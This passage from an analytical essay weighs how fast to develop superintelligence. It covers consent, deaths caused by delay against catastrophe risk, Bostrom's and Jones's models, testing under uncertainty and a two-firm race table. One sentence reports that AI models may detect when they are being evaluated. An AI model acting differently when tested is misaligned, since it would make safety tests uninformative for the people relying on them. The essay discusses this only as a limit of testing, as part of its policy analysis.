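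The surgery comparison also raises the problem of consent. Patients decide whether to have an operation, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether to build superintelligence. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the paper treats the patient's wishes as irrelevant and lets a planner decide. People may also want things that a count of life-years doesn't include, such as a future for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that a patient needs to know the odds before deciding, and that his analysis can inform the choice whoever makes it.

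Individual wishes matter here because people may oppose an early launch even if they stand to gain from it. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain than most people. Yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

Defenders of speed can reply that delay also imposes losses without consent. About five million people die each month, and nobody has asked them whether they would rather take the risk of building superintelligence. If it would have saved them, a rule that requires everyone's agreement before building it lets them die because other people are cautious, and waiting could not win everyone's agreement either.

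This is a good answer to the claim that only developers impose risks, but the two losses differ. The people who die during a delay die of illnesses and accidents that would have killed them anyway, while a catastrophe would kill people who might have lived for decades. A delay can also end when the evidence improves, although too late for those who die in the meantime. A lab's investors impose the risk on others while collecting a private return, so they have a reason to overestimate the benefits. When consent is impossible, a fair process could at least give some say to people who do not profit, for example through a law or an independent regulator.

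### What to do when nobody knows the odds

All these calculations need probabilities that nobody knows, so an advocate of almost any policy can find numbers to support it. In Jones's first model with γ = 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Bostrom's waiting times range from zero to more than 1,000 years, depending on the inputs.

People have to choose how fast to develop AI under uncertainty, whether or not they calculate the tradeoff. The models are useful for finding which conclusions hold when the inputs change. Extra wealth alone justifies little risk unless γ is close to 1. Medical benefits could justify much more risk, but only if a safer route would not provide them. A pause just before deployment is worthwhile in most of Bostrom's scenarios when the initial risk is 20% or more.

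Testing can also replace some of the guesswork. In one of Bostrom's models, developers start with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. They test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth, then launch sooner if it passes and wait longer if it fails. Testing raises expected welfare in all eight scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. The gains are small partly because the tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests could be even less informative if, as Anthropic has warned, models detect when they are being evaluated. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if decision-makers let the results change what they do.

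### Why a firm may choose differently from society

Jones's model assumes a planner who decides for everyone, but no such planner exists. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma model* calls the assumption that society can make a collective decision about AI "a big if!" Two competing firms might accept every number in the analysis and still choose differently from the planner.

Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a launch in a year has an 18% chance. At today's death rate, a year's delay is as bad for people alive now as adding about 0.6 percentage points of risk. Waiting reduces the risk by 2 points, so society should wait. Now suppose two equally strong firms care only about winning the market and surviving to enjoy it. If one launches a year before the other, it has a 60% chance of winning. The table shows the first firm's chance of both winning and surviving, assuming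 a 20% risk of killing everyone if either firm launches now.

| First firm's choice | Rival launches now | Rival waits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 40% | 48% |
| Wait a year | 32% | 41% |

The first firm does better by launching now, whatever its rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. So both launch and each gets 40%, though each would get 41% if both waited. This is the race problem from the earlier models, and here it arises even though the firms agree with society about the danger. A rule that made both wait would leave both firms and the public better off.

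Besides competition, self-interest can also contribute to the difference. Binder found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. An ageing executive may have a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year, while humanity's chance of extinction from other causes may be 0.1%. By the test above, the executive should accept over 20 times as much added risk as humanity should for a month of acceleration. An investor's best choice can differ from society's in the same way, even without financial returns.
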